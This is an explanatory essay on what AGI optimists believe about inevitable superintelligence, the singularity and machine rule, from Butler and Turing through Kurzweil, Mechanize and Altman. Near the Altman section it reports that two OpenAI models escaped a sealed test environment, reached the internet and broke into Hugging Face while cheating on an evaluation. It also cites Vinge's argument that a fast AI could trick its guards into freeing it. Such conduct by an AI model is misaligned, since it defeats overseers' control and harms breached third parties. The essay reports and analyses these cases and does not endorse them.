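# What AGI optimists believe: inevitable superintelligence, the singularity and rule by machines

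## The three beliefs and where they came from

AGI optimists expect artificial general intelligence, or something beyond it, and think it will be good on the whole. Observers often attribute three beliefs to them. The first is that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is inevitable. The second is that its arrival will set off a technological singularity, a burst of change so fast that human life cannot go on as before. The third is that machines will then rule in place of humans. Many optimists hold one or two of these beliefs and reject the rest, and some people who hold all three dread the result.

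### What the words mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all intellectual work. Definitions vary, so two people who give different dates for its arrival may be predicting different things. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Georgetown University scholars Fisher and Severini (2025) deliberately avoid a precise definition and use the term to mean only AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence across a range of tasks. A system could meet that definition years before it could do nearly all intellectual work.

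Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book popularized the word, wrote of "intellects that greatly outperform the best current human minds". Yorick Wilks (2019), a critic of Bostrom's, notes that Bostrom concedes the definition is vague. For example, "outperform" could mean being faster or being different in kind. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished the two in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He used "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind running at enormous speed and "strong superhumanity" for a better sort of mind. To illustrate the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years, and doubted that it would arrive at a single human insight.

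A technological singularity is a point at which technological change becomes so fast that nobody can predict human affairs or carry them on as before. Fisher and Severini report that the researcher Anders Sandberg counted nine overlapping theories of what the singularity would be. In *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), a report for a London think tank called the Sapience Project, Amnon Eden found three elements common to every careful account: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration is a rising rate of growth in some quantity, such as the number of computations a dollar buys. Discontinuity is the break, which Eden explains with the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer can see nothing. Accounts of the break put its length at anywhere from a few hours to several decades.

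Most writers propose that a singularity would come about through an intelligence explosion, in which AI designs better AI, which designs still better AI, at increasing speed. Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI repeatedly building more capable successors with little human guidance. Many writers treat "intelligence explosion" and "singularity" as synonyms, but the first is a possible cause of the second and could happen without it. For example, AI could improve itself rapidly inside a laboratory while the world outside changed at an ordinary pace.

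### From Butler to Vinge

The belief in machine rule is the oldest of the three. Samuel Butler wrote about it in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, dated 13 June 1863 and signed "Cellarius". He began with the lever, the wedge and the pulley and asked what the progress of machinery meant for the future of the human race. As John Osborne summarises it in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*, Butler suggested that machines were evolving much as animals do, were gaining ground on people daily, and would eventually enslave them. Butler reworked the idea in "The Book of the Machines", a chapter of his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872).

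Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science, made two BBC radio broadcasts on thinking machines in 1951. In "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", he asked listeners to assume for the sake of argument that such machines were possible. He reasoned that they would soon overtake human powers, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", he concluded, citing the novel *Erewhon*. In the other broadcast, he said that people might keep the machines subservient, for instance by switching off the power at strategic moments, but that the human species would still feel humbled. He expected the danger, if it came at all, within the next thousand years.

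Biographers have often treated Turing's remark about machine control as a joke or as the boast of a reckless scientist. Bernardo Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, interprets it as serious satire aimed at intellectuals who would sooner give up independent thought than power. In his account, Turing hoped that machines taught by ordinary individuals would spread power more widely. If Gonçalves is right, Turing partly welcomed the machine control he forecast. However, Gonçalves infers this attitude from several years of Turing's writing, and Turing does not say in the broadcast itself that machine control would be good.

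The idea of a singularity began separately, and at first concerned technology as a whole rather than intelligent machines. Stanislaw Ulam, in *John von Neumann*, his 1958 obituary of his fellow mathematician, recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology. This progress seemed to be approaching an "essential singularity" in human history, past which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Fisher and Severini draw attention to an overlooked forerunner of von Neumann, the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams extrapolated a general "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal extraction doubled. He later extended the law to thought, and predicted that the rate of progress would look like a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

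I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on codebreaking with Turing during the war, supplied the missing mechanism. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could in turn design better ones, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The definition doesn't specify how large each improvement would be or how long it would take, and a series of ever smaller improvements would not sustain an explosion. Modern disputes about the explosion are largely about the size and speed of these improvements.

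Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People sometimes leave out this condition when they quote him. A web page of his sayings, organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, ends the sentence just before it. The same page also quotes him as saying that "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good therefore believed that people needed the machine and that its docility would make it safe. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one by the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did.

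Vinge combined these ideas. The earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *Singularity* is a short piece he published in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then become as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He added that science-fiction writers already felt the problem because they could no longer extrapolate plausibly to an interstellar future. Years later he explained that he and von Neumann had both seen progress running beyond human understanding, but that he thought the fundamental cause was that technology would create something smarter than a human.

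His 1993 paper, written for a NASA symposium, gave the idea its lasting form. Vinge named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user becomes superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He would be surprised, he wrote, if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Fisher and Severini find three mechanisms of change in the paper:

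1. Technology accelerates. Vinge took the steady improvement of computer hardware as his main evidence.
2. An intelligence explosion follows. Once minds greater than human ones drive progress, part of that progress is the creation of still greater minds on a shorter timescale.
3. People compete. Every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage, in Vinge's view, that a law against it would only ensure that somebody else got there first.

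The new element was competition, which turned a forecast about engineering into a claim about politics. Vinge expected progress to continue even if all the world's governments understood the threat and were in deadly fear of it, writing that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will."

The word "can" matters in that sentence, because Vinge took seriously the possibility that machines would never think. He reported that a minority of participants at a 1992 workshop suspected that single neurons compute far more than most scientists assume, which might leave the hardware of the day ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. In that case, he thought, hardware progress would level off early in the twenty-first century, machines would never think, and people would live through a golden age that was also the end of progress. In a later remark, quoted in Elon University's profile of him,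 he called his vision very narrow: if people ever make machines as smart as humans, smarter ones will follow soon after. Vinge's list of his own essays in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* includes a 2007 talk titled "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?" He was much less certain that the engineering would work than that people would compete to build such machines.

### The lists that observers drew up

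Most inventories of what believers in superintelligence believe come from other people, often hostile ones. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, an article from spring 2015, described a "Church of Singularitarians" with three dogmas. Artificial superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future. Humanity runs a major risk of falling under its domination. And the present generation has a primary duty to ensure either that the singularity does not happen or that it turns out benign. Floridi took the church to a wider public in a 2016 essay, *Should we be afraid of AI?*

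The three beliefs express fears at least as much as hopes. The believers Floridi named in 2015 were Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, and he named them because they had issued warnings. His third dogma also conflicts with the idea that superintelligence is inevitable, because people can't have a duty to prevent something unavoidable. The first dogma has grown weaker over the years. *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (Floridi, 2022) restates it as the belief that superintelligence is "likely or at least not impossible". On that wording, anyone who merely declines to rule out superintelligence accepts the first dogma, including Floridi, who thinks superintelligence is logically possible but utterly implausible.

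Kevin Kelly's *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), an essay for the technology magazine *Wired*, also started from fears about AI. Audiences kept asking him whether AI would take all the jobs and resources and drive humans extinct. Kelly had noticed that all nine prominent figures on a panel at a recent conference called superhuman AI inevitable and not far off. He identified five assumptions behind the takeover story and answered each with a counter-claim.

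| What believers assume, according to Kelly | What Kelly holds instead |
|---|---|
| AI is already overtaking people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing |
| Engineers will give AI a general-purpose mind like the human one | Human minds are not general-purpose, and AI minds will not be either |
| Silicon can hold human intelligence | Cost will limit the imitation of human thought in other materials |
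| Intelligence can grow without limit | Every dimension of intelligence is finite |
| An exploding superintelligence could solve most human problems | Intelligence is only one ingredient of progress |

Of Kelly's five assumptions, only the last is a hope. The other four concern what is technically possible, and a person could accept all of them and be terrified. The list also doesn't mention who would be in charge. The assumptions are supposed to support the story of a machine takeover, but that story needs a further argument about how a very capable machine would gain control.

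Fisher and Severini, writing eight years later and more coolly, divide the debate into "transformationalists", who think AI may soon reach AGI and transform society, and "skeptics", who doubt it, with strong and weak versions of each. Strong transformationalists regard the transformation as certain. Vinge is the main example, alongside the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the company leaders Sam Altman and Mustafa Suleyman. Weak transformationalists regard it as probable. Their main example is Bostrom, who said the outcome depended on present technological trends continuing and on superintelligence proving feasible. He expected both conditions to hold but did not claim to be certain of either. Weak skeptics accept long-range forecasting but dispute the projected trends. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, think such forecasts are not worth making or cannot be made in any meaningful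 way.

On this account, the camps differ in their answers to three questions that no experiment has settled: whether a non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead it makes sense to predict technology, and what shape progress takes. Fisher and Severini offer a simple scheme for the third question, which compares the growth of innovations (I) with the growth of bottlenecks (B), the obstacles that hold back further innovation. If B exceeds I, the world stagnates. If the two keep pace, progress stays steady. If I exceeds B, each innovation makes the next one easier and the result is a singularity. The scheme has no units and predicts nothing by itself, but it does show that believers in a singularity need innovations to grow faster than bottlenecks, not just to be impressive.

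The classification leaves open whether the transformation would be good or bad, so both Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and the investors who welcome it are transformationalists. Hinton has attributed the difference between the hopeful and the fearful to temperament, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed". Eden found a similar split between two scenarios that people call the "singularity". In one, superintelligent software appears, and most accounts of that are grim. In the other, people merge with technology and become superintelligent themselves, which most accounts describe as a deliverance from disease, ageing and hunger.

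### Several claims under each belief

"Superintelligence is inevitable" can mean two things. Strong inevitability is the claim that someone will build superintelligence whatever people decide. Weak inevitability is the claim that someone will very likely build it if present incentives and policies continue. A believer in the weak claim can consistently campaign for a treaty to stop it, while a believer in the strong claim has to regard the campaign as futile. This distinction is about whether human choices could change the outcome, whereas the one Fisher and Severini draw is about how sure a person is. Vinge, for example, was unsure whether the engineering would work, but he thought that if it did, no decision by governments could hold it back.

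The belief that AGI is inevitable also brings it closer, because companies and states that hold this belief have a reason to race to build it first. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Their argument is based on incentives rather than measurement. If it is sound, it weakens the case for strong inevitability, because the outcome would depend on beliefs that could change.

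A "singularity", likewise, may be an event in AI research or an event in society. In the narrow sense, AI takes over the work of improving AI, and progress in that field keeps accelerating. In the broad sense, the economy, science and daily life change beyond recognition. Good's argument leads directly only to the narrow sense, since a machine can design better machines without curing a disease or building anything else. Von Neumann's remark was about the broad sense. Kelly's objection to what he calls "thinkism" applies to the step from the narrow sense to the broad one. However clever the researcher, experiments on living cells take days, months or years, because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Someone who accepts this objection can still believe in very rapid AI research.

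Machine rule can mean either delegation or transfer of authority. Delegation means letting a machine decide or act while a person keeps the right and the practical ability to overrule it. Transfer of authority means people have lost the legal right or the practical ability to overrule the machine. Turing described one in each broadcast. As long as somebody can cut the power at a strategic moment, and would do it, the machines hold delegated power, however much they decide. Once they "take control", the switch has stopped working or nobody is able to use it. A society's laws alone don't determine which arrangement it has. A minister who signs whatever a system recommends, because no one on the staff could judge the recommendation or act without it, still has the legal right to overrule the system but has lost the practical ability.

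Each of these claims is a prediction, and people can predict an outcome without approving of it. Vinge expected the human era to end and thought the aftermath might be "pretty bad", with physical extinction among the possibilities. Successionism, by contrast, is the view that AI should inherit humanity's place and that this would be a good outcome. A successionist need not think the handover is certain, and may even fear that people will prevent it.

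### Holding one belief without the others

None of the three beliefs entails another, and some of the people who first worked on these ideas accepted one while rejecting another. According to Eden, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts that change is accelerating and that superintelligence will emerge, but he doesn't consider this a singularity because he thinks it is no more momentous than earlier rises in complexity, such as the appearance of life. According to Vinge, the engineer Eric Drexler agreed that superhuman intelligences would soon be available, but he didn't think they had to rule, arguing that people could confine them with physical barriers or built-in rules and use their results safely. Someone who agreed with both men, and who also thought no government could stop the work, would believe only that superintelligence is inevitable.

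Von Neumann is an example of how someone can believe in the singularity without holding the other two beliefs. Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, not a superhuman intellect. On that reading, human affairs pass a point of no return without superintelligence, and people remain in charge of their machines.

Butler's account of rule by machines does not require superintelligence or a sudden break. The machines of 1863 had essentially no intelligence, and he imagined them slowly gaining a little ground each day.

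The three beliefs are logically independent, but they are still connected. If AI research did run away, its supervisors would have less time to understand the results, and a transfer of authority to machines would become more likely. Vinge made this connection in his reply to Drexler. He argued that a mind running a million times faster than its guards would, over years of its own time, find some "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. He added that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able, and that competition would favour the more dangerous one. These arguments draw on the other two beliefs, the first on great speed and the second on unstoppable rivalry. Someone who doubts either has less reason to accept Vinge's conclusion about control.

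## The optimists' case

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, has made what Fisher and Severini regard as the most ambitious attempt to prove that a singularity must come. He thinks most forecasters wrongly assume that change will continue at the pace they are used to. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) estimated that the pace was doubling about every ten years. Because he also thought the doublings were getting closer together, he expected the twenty-first century to contain about 20,000 years of progress at the speed of 2001, compared with about 25 for the twentieth century. A steady doubling every decade would give nearer 15,000 years.

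### Kurzweil's cascade of S-curves

Kurzweil attributes the acceleration to feedback. Engineers use one generation of tools to build the next, as when they design new chips on existing computers, so each generation arrives sooner than the last. Progress in any single technology follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then steeply, and then leveling off as the method reaches its limits. According to Kurzweil, engineers then switch to a different method, which begins a steeper S-curve. Together, these curves produce exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time.

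His best example is computing. He plotted 49 machines from across the twentieth century by how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. That number rose through five technologies, from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to take over.

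Kurzweil also offers a small mathematical model, in which V is the computing power that a dollar buys and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge (V = aW) and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to power (dW/dt = bV). Together these give dW/dt = abW, so W grows exponentially. If spending on computers, N, also grows exponentially, the second equation becomes dW/dt = bNV. The growth rate then rises with N, which produces what he calls a double exponential.

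The model depends mainly on its assumption about how knowledge accumulates. It assumes that doubling a computer's power always doubles the rate at which it yields new knowledge, however much people have already discovered. If later discoveries are harder to make than earlier ones, knowledge grows more slowly than the model predicts, and only rising spending can keep the curve exponential. Kurzweil defends the model by showing that it fits a century of machines. This is good evidence for the trend but much weaker evidence for the mechanism, since some other cause could have produced the same curve.

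To predict when computers would match the human brain, Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which makes 20 million billion calculations per second. He predicted that a thousand dollars would buy that much computing by about 2023, and the equivalent of all human brains together by about 2049. He pointed out that these dates hardly depend on the estimate, because at the rate of growth he assumed, an error of a factor of 100 moves a date by only about six years.

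He thought human-level AI would also need software, which he expected to come mainly from copying the brain, with robots the size of blood cells scanning it from inside by 2030. This part of the forecast doesn't follow from the price of computing, so someone could accept every point on his graph and still doubt the date for human-level AI.

Kurzweil is best known for his predictions for 2029 and 2045. For 2029, he predicts an AI that can "do everything that any human being can do", a definition quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), which shares its title with a better-known essay by Dario Amodei. By 2045, he expects people to have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with the machines, and he calls this merger the singularity.

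Kurzweil regards these as more than extrapolations. He traces the law back through the evolution of life to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang, and Fisher and Severini note that he calls the singularity humanity's "destiny". This is why he considers it inevitable, and many critics have accused him of preaching. When a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." The evidence is weaker for his larger claims, because a list of the great steps in cosmic evolution depends on who chooses the steps, while price records for calculating machines are measurements.

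### Modis's larger S-curve

Theodore Modis, a physicist who works as a forecaster, compiled one such list, and Kurzweil used its data in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Modis drew the opposite conclusion from the data, arguing in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. Growth in a limited space follows a logistic curve, the simplest S-curve. The growth rate depends on both how much has already grown and how much room remains, so the curve looks just like an exponential while there is plenty of room.

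He calculated that the two curves are clearly apart, by about 15%, once the S-curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, which is then about seven times the present level. He judged that US oil production, transistors per chip and world population had each begun to seem explosive at between 7% and 13% of its eventual ceiling. That would leave room for growth by a factor of 14 at most. Growth on that scale would change a good deal, but he thought it would fall far short of a singularity.

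Modis agreed that small S-curves can follow one another in a cascade, but he argued that together they trace a larger S-curve that also levels off. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four bursts over three centuries, and then there were none left to find.

In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil complained that Modis had attacked a straw man. He said his law of accelerating returns covers the price-performance and capacity of information technology, such as calculations per second per dollar, and not car accidents, AIDS cases, GDP or the number of people online. He agreed that "the number of people doing anything is going to saturate". He accepted that computing has a limit too, but based on the physics of matter and energy, he put it trillions of times above the level at the time.

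Both men believe in a ceiling, but they disagree by about eleven orders of magnitude over where it is, and neither has a good way of finding it. Modis reasons by analogy with oil and populations, which may have little in common with computing. Kurzweil uses physics to establish what is possible, but engineers may stop far short of that because the next step costs too much. And if GDP has nothing to do with the law, as Kurzweil replied, then the law alone can't show that ordinary economic life will accelerate. Modis had raised GDP in answer to a graph in Kurzweil's own book.

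Modis wrote that internet use in the United States had already reached its ceiling at 72% of the population. He expected it to rise little above 67% in the European Union, and to go from 18% to 33% in the rest of the world within ten years. Use has since risen well above all three levels. He had allowed for a new S-curve after a lull of about a decade, but Kurzweil had been describing growth through successive curves all along, and the allowance makes Modis's method less useful. If a new curve can always begin, a forecaster who sees growth slowing can't tell whether it has reached a final ceiling or only paused.

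Modis's list of 28 major milestones in history, from the Big Bang to the internet, gave a more direct test. He assumed that they were all equally important and that the complexity each one added was inversely proportional to the time until the next. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, fitted two curves to these complexity values. The exponential curve implied five new milestones between 2009 and 2021, but he had seen none. The S-curve put the next one in 2033. After ChatGPT and its rivals appeared, Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counted AI as a milestone and dated it to 2023.

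That was 14 years later than the exponential had predicted and ten years earlier than the S-curve had. The S-curve did better, particularly since the exponential also predicted four more milestones by 2021, but its prediction was still poor. Modis now expects the next comparable break in 2050–2052, with longer and longer gaps after that. These forecasts depend on someone's judgment about which events count as great. Modis himself has suggested that milestones may crowd together near the present only because people remember recent events better. He added 25 milestones supplied by ChatGPT to his latest data, but these seem unlikely to correct any such bias.

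Vernor Vinge, who commented on the same chapter, thought the important questions were how much computing and software superhuman intelligence requires and whether progress will get that far. This seems right, and it makes the shape of the curve less important than either man supposed. Progress that follows an S-curve still leads to superintelligence if it levels off above the human level, but not if it levels off below, even after a century of exponential growth.

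### Mechanize's argument for inevitability

Kurzweil's law describes the rate of technological progress and leaves out the people who decide what to build. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that those people have very little choice. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, rather than to the ship's captain people imagine. Barriers can delay the water but can't stop it from reaching the valley floor.

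They start from the way inventions depend on one another. Nobody could make a telescope before somebody had learned to grind lenses. Technologies therefore form a tree that people discover rather than design. If this is so, an invention should appear soon after its prerequisites do, and often in several places at once. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886 without knowing of each other. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain independently built jet engines in the 1930s. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. These optimists think language models also fit the pattern. By their estimate, the computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

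Whole societies also converge. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years. Yet they too had irrigation, street grids, the concept of zero, currency, tax officials and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and that societies find it whatever their culture.

One objection to inevitability is that people have rejected technologies before. The United States nearly stopped building nuclear power stations, and no country has cloned a human being. Barnett and colleagues answer that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal and gas do the same job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to prevent it. Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery also failed in the early nineteenth century,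 as did American restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s. They concede that human cloning looks like a real exception, but argue that a single generation of restraint is weak evidence because cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage.

They conclude that no one can hold back a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage. In their view, AI offers one because a machine could in principle do any task, and a country that refused it would soon fall far behind. They think the same pressure rules out a compromise in which AI only assists workers, because companies that automate fully will beat those that don't. A person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, but a manufacturer can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

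The history of simultaneous invention shows only that an invention rarely depends on one inventor. If Hall had given up, the world would still have had cheap aluminium from Héroult. But nobody was trying to prevent cheap aluminium, so the case isn't evidence of what happens when governments act together to stop something. The essay's only evidence on that question is a few examples of failed bans. Some of these were attempts by one country to keep a technology from others that wanted it, which is harder than an agreement among countries that all fear the same thing. Luke Drago, who founded a rival sort of AI company, answers the essay point by point in *Technocalvinism*. He notes, for instance, that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts.

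The essay is also about automation, and superintelligence is a further step. Machines could do every existing job about as well as people without far exceeding the best human minds. The economic pressure probably continues past that point, since a company would pay for a machine that was a better engineer than anyone it could hire. But the essay doesn't make that argument, and its evidence about jobs doesn't establish it.

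Barnett and colleagues keep their prediction separate from their value judgement, which some people on both sides don't do. They argue first that full automation will come and then that it would be good, and they end by inviting software engineers to apply for a job. Drago thinks that someone who believed in inevitability wouldn't need to recruit. This isn't quite fair, because Barnett and colleagues claim only that full automation is inevitable. People can still affect when it arrives, and if it brings cures for diseases, an earlier arrival would save lives.

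### "If we don't, others will"

The essay makes a shorter argument near the start that has much influence in practice. Barnett and colleagues write that their only real choice is whether to hasten the revolution or "wait for others to initiate it in our absence". Vinge said much the same about governments in 1993. A developer who reasons this way assumes that if it doesn't build the technology, a competitor will, so abstaining would mean giving up the profits and its influence over how things turn out, with nothing gained in return.

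This is reasonable advice for one company in a crowded field, provided that its rivals are about as capable and no more careful. But it doesn't show that the companies collectively have no choice, because a treaty or a law could change all at once the behaviour that each company takes as fixed. The argument therefore supports only weak inevitability. Strong inevitability requires showing that no agreement could hold. Barnett and colleagues believe this because of the failed bans, though they allow that regulation might delay a technology. They don't estimate how long. Their essay is consistent with a delay of five years or a hundred, a difference that would matter greatly to anyone alive today.

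### Altman's gentle singularity

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has recently done much to change what optimists mean by a singularity. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay from June 2025, he wrote that "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is a point beyond which nobody can see, but Altman still gave a timetable. He said that agents doing real cognitive work had arrived in 2025, that systems able to come up with new insights would probably follow in 2026, and that robots able to do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027. He expected people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes, while intelligence and energy became "wildly abundant".

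He described several feedback loops that could drive the change. Scientists were already telling him that AI made them two or three times as productive, and some of them were using it for research on AI itself. If they could do ten years of research in a year, or in a month, progress would speed up. He called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", since people were still making the improvements. AI's earnings were paying for more data centres. Later, robots might build more robots and the factories to make their chips.

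Altman thinks all this will feel manageable to the people living through it. "The singularity happens bit by bit", he wrote, and people get used to each new wonder. He compares progress to an exponential curve, which looks vertical ahead and flat behind from any point on it.

Altman's curve is much the same as Kurzweil's. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that there would be no rupture mathematically, because growth rates would stay finite, but that it would feel like one because progress would become too fast for people with unenhanced brains to follow. Altman disagrees about how it will feel. He thinks people can adapt to almost anything, and cites how quickly they got used to ChatGPT. This is some evidence, but only about tools that wait for instructions, and a new kind of software is easier to get used to than a decade of science every month.

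Readers immediately disagreed about the essay. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, placed Altman in the "slow takeoff" camp, which expects self-improvement to accelerate gradually, and reported that others accused him of shameless hype. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from a pro-growth newsletter, liked the message but noted that Altman had a stake in the matter and asked whether his timeline was too short. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) was harsher and took the essay's thesis to be that AI is all upside. This overstates the thesis, since Altman also wrote that whole classes of jobs would go away and that a small misalignment multiplied by hundreds of millions of users could do a great deal of harm. However, he gave these problems far less space than the benefits and assumed that society would cope.

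On 25 July 2026, Sam Altman said on the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity", adding that he expected the effect on the world to be "hugely positive". A few days before that, the company had revealed that two OpenAI models had escaped from a sealed test environment, reached the open internet and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that the models were trying to cheat on an internal evaluation.

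Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the incident did not prove this. In a singularity, he argued, AI would set its own goals and sustain itself. These models were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could shut them down. Jackson is right about the incident, but his test is for whether machines are independent. Progress could become too fast to follow even if every machine did exactly as it was told, and the singularity von Neumann originally described did not depend on machines disobeying.

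Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, made two objections. The first is that today's models don't improve themselves. A model's internal settings stay fixed after training, and the model that broke into Hugging Face was unchanged afterwards. This is true of a single model, but the machines in Good's intelligence explosion design better successors and need not alter themselves. The second objection is stronger: people start every round of training and engineering. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* likewise reported that humans still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing.

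Their other objection is that intelligence has no single scale on which a machine could overtake a person. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. Kevin Kelly made the same point in 2017. This objection weakens loose claims about machines becoming "smarter than us" more than it weakens the idea of runaway progress. If machines can do the particular tasks that make up AI research, that research can accelerate, even if the same machines still fail at things children find easy.

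Part of the trouble is that "singularity" now has so many meanings. In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, Zahn (2026) took Altman to mean that AI could now improve itself. Going by Altman's own essay, the claim might mean only that AI keeps getting better and people keep getting used to it. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that if daily life stays normal during the transformation, anyone can treat each new capability as another sign that the singularity has arrived.

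The fact that ordinary life continues doesn't count against the gradual version of the singularity, because Altman predicted that it would. His dated predictions are a better test, and he has done well on the one for 2026. By August, according to Axios, OpenAI said that its Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. But someone who expected fast, steady progress without a singularity could have made the same prediction.

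The essay's claim that the rate of progress will keep rising is what distinguishes a singularity from ordinary progress. It would count heavily against Altman if AI did most of the work of AI research in the early 2030s and the field still advanced no faster than it did in 2025. It would also count heavily against him if AI research sped up for a long period while medicine, energy and manufacturing did not, since he promised acceleration in all of them. Because he hasn't given a rate or a deadline, "we are in the singularity" is closer to a description of how the present feels to him than to a forecast that could be proved wrong.

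### The promised benefits

Optimists hope mostly for faster science. Altman regards ideas and energy as the two things that have always limited human progress. He thinks that with plenty of both, and good governance, people can in theory have anything else. He expects the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of the electricity it uses as robots take over building data centres. He suggests that by 2035 researchers might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonising space the next. Barnett and colleagues look forward to cures that greatly lengthen life, an end to chronic pain, and a greater capacity for joy.

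Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a more careful account in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He hoped this would prevent or cure nearly all infectious diseases, eliminate most cancers, and perhaps double the human lifespan. He also hoped AI would help cure most mental illness and bring rapid economic growth to poor countries.

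In the essay, Amodei rejected the idea that a superior intelligence would transform the world in days, because experiments take time, some data doesn't exist, and people and laws get in the way. His five to ten years is an estimate of how fast science could go despite those obstacles. It is still a guess, but readers can dispute his reasoning step by step, which is harder to do with Altman's 2035.

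Amodei's later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), is mainly about danger. Amodei discusses AI systems that act against their makers, people who use AI to cause mass destruction or seize power, and job losses on a huge scale. He remained optimistic about the long-term outcome, but he thought humanity would get AI's benefits only if it first came through a dangerous period. He also moved closer to Mechanize's view that no one can prevent the technology, arguing that if one company didn't build it, others would do so nearly as fast.

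Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quotes Amodei on the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote for its AI, Claude, which encourages Claude to think of itself as an ethical and balanced person. He compared the document to "a letter from a deceased parent sealed until adulthood". He was describing its tone, but it is a striking image for a company to choose, since a dead parent can no longer step in. In the same collection, Altman says he gets nervous when people think they can safely continue training because "their model is a nice guy". He also asks whose values an AI should follow when groups of people disagree. In 2025, he had proposed first making sure that AI systems act on what people collectively want, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available so that no person, company or country holds too much of it.

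Optimists and their critics both tend to attribute each other's views to self-interest. Marc Andreessen, an AI investor, dismissed pessimists as "naive ideologues" or "self-interested opportunists" in a 2023 essay that Fisher and Severini quote. Altman, Amodei and the writers at Mechanize all stand to gain if investors and recruits believe them. This is a reason to check their claims, but it isn't by itself evidence that the claims are false.

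### Who believes what

The table shows what six optimists or groups of optimists have said about each belief. A dash means that their quoted statements don't address it.

| Optimist | Superintelligence is inevitable | There will be a singularity | Machines will rule |
|---|---|---|---|
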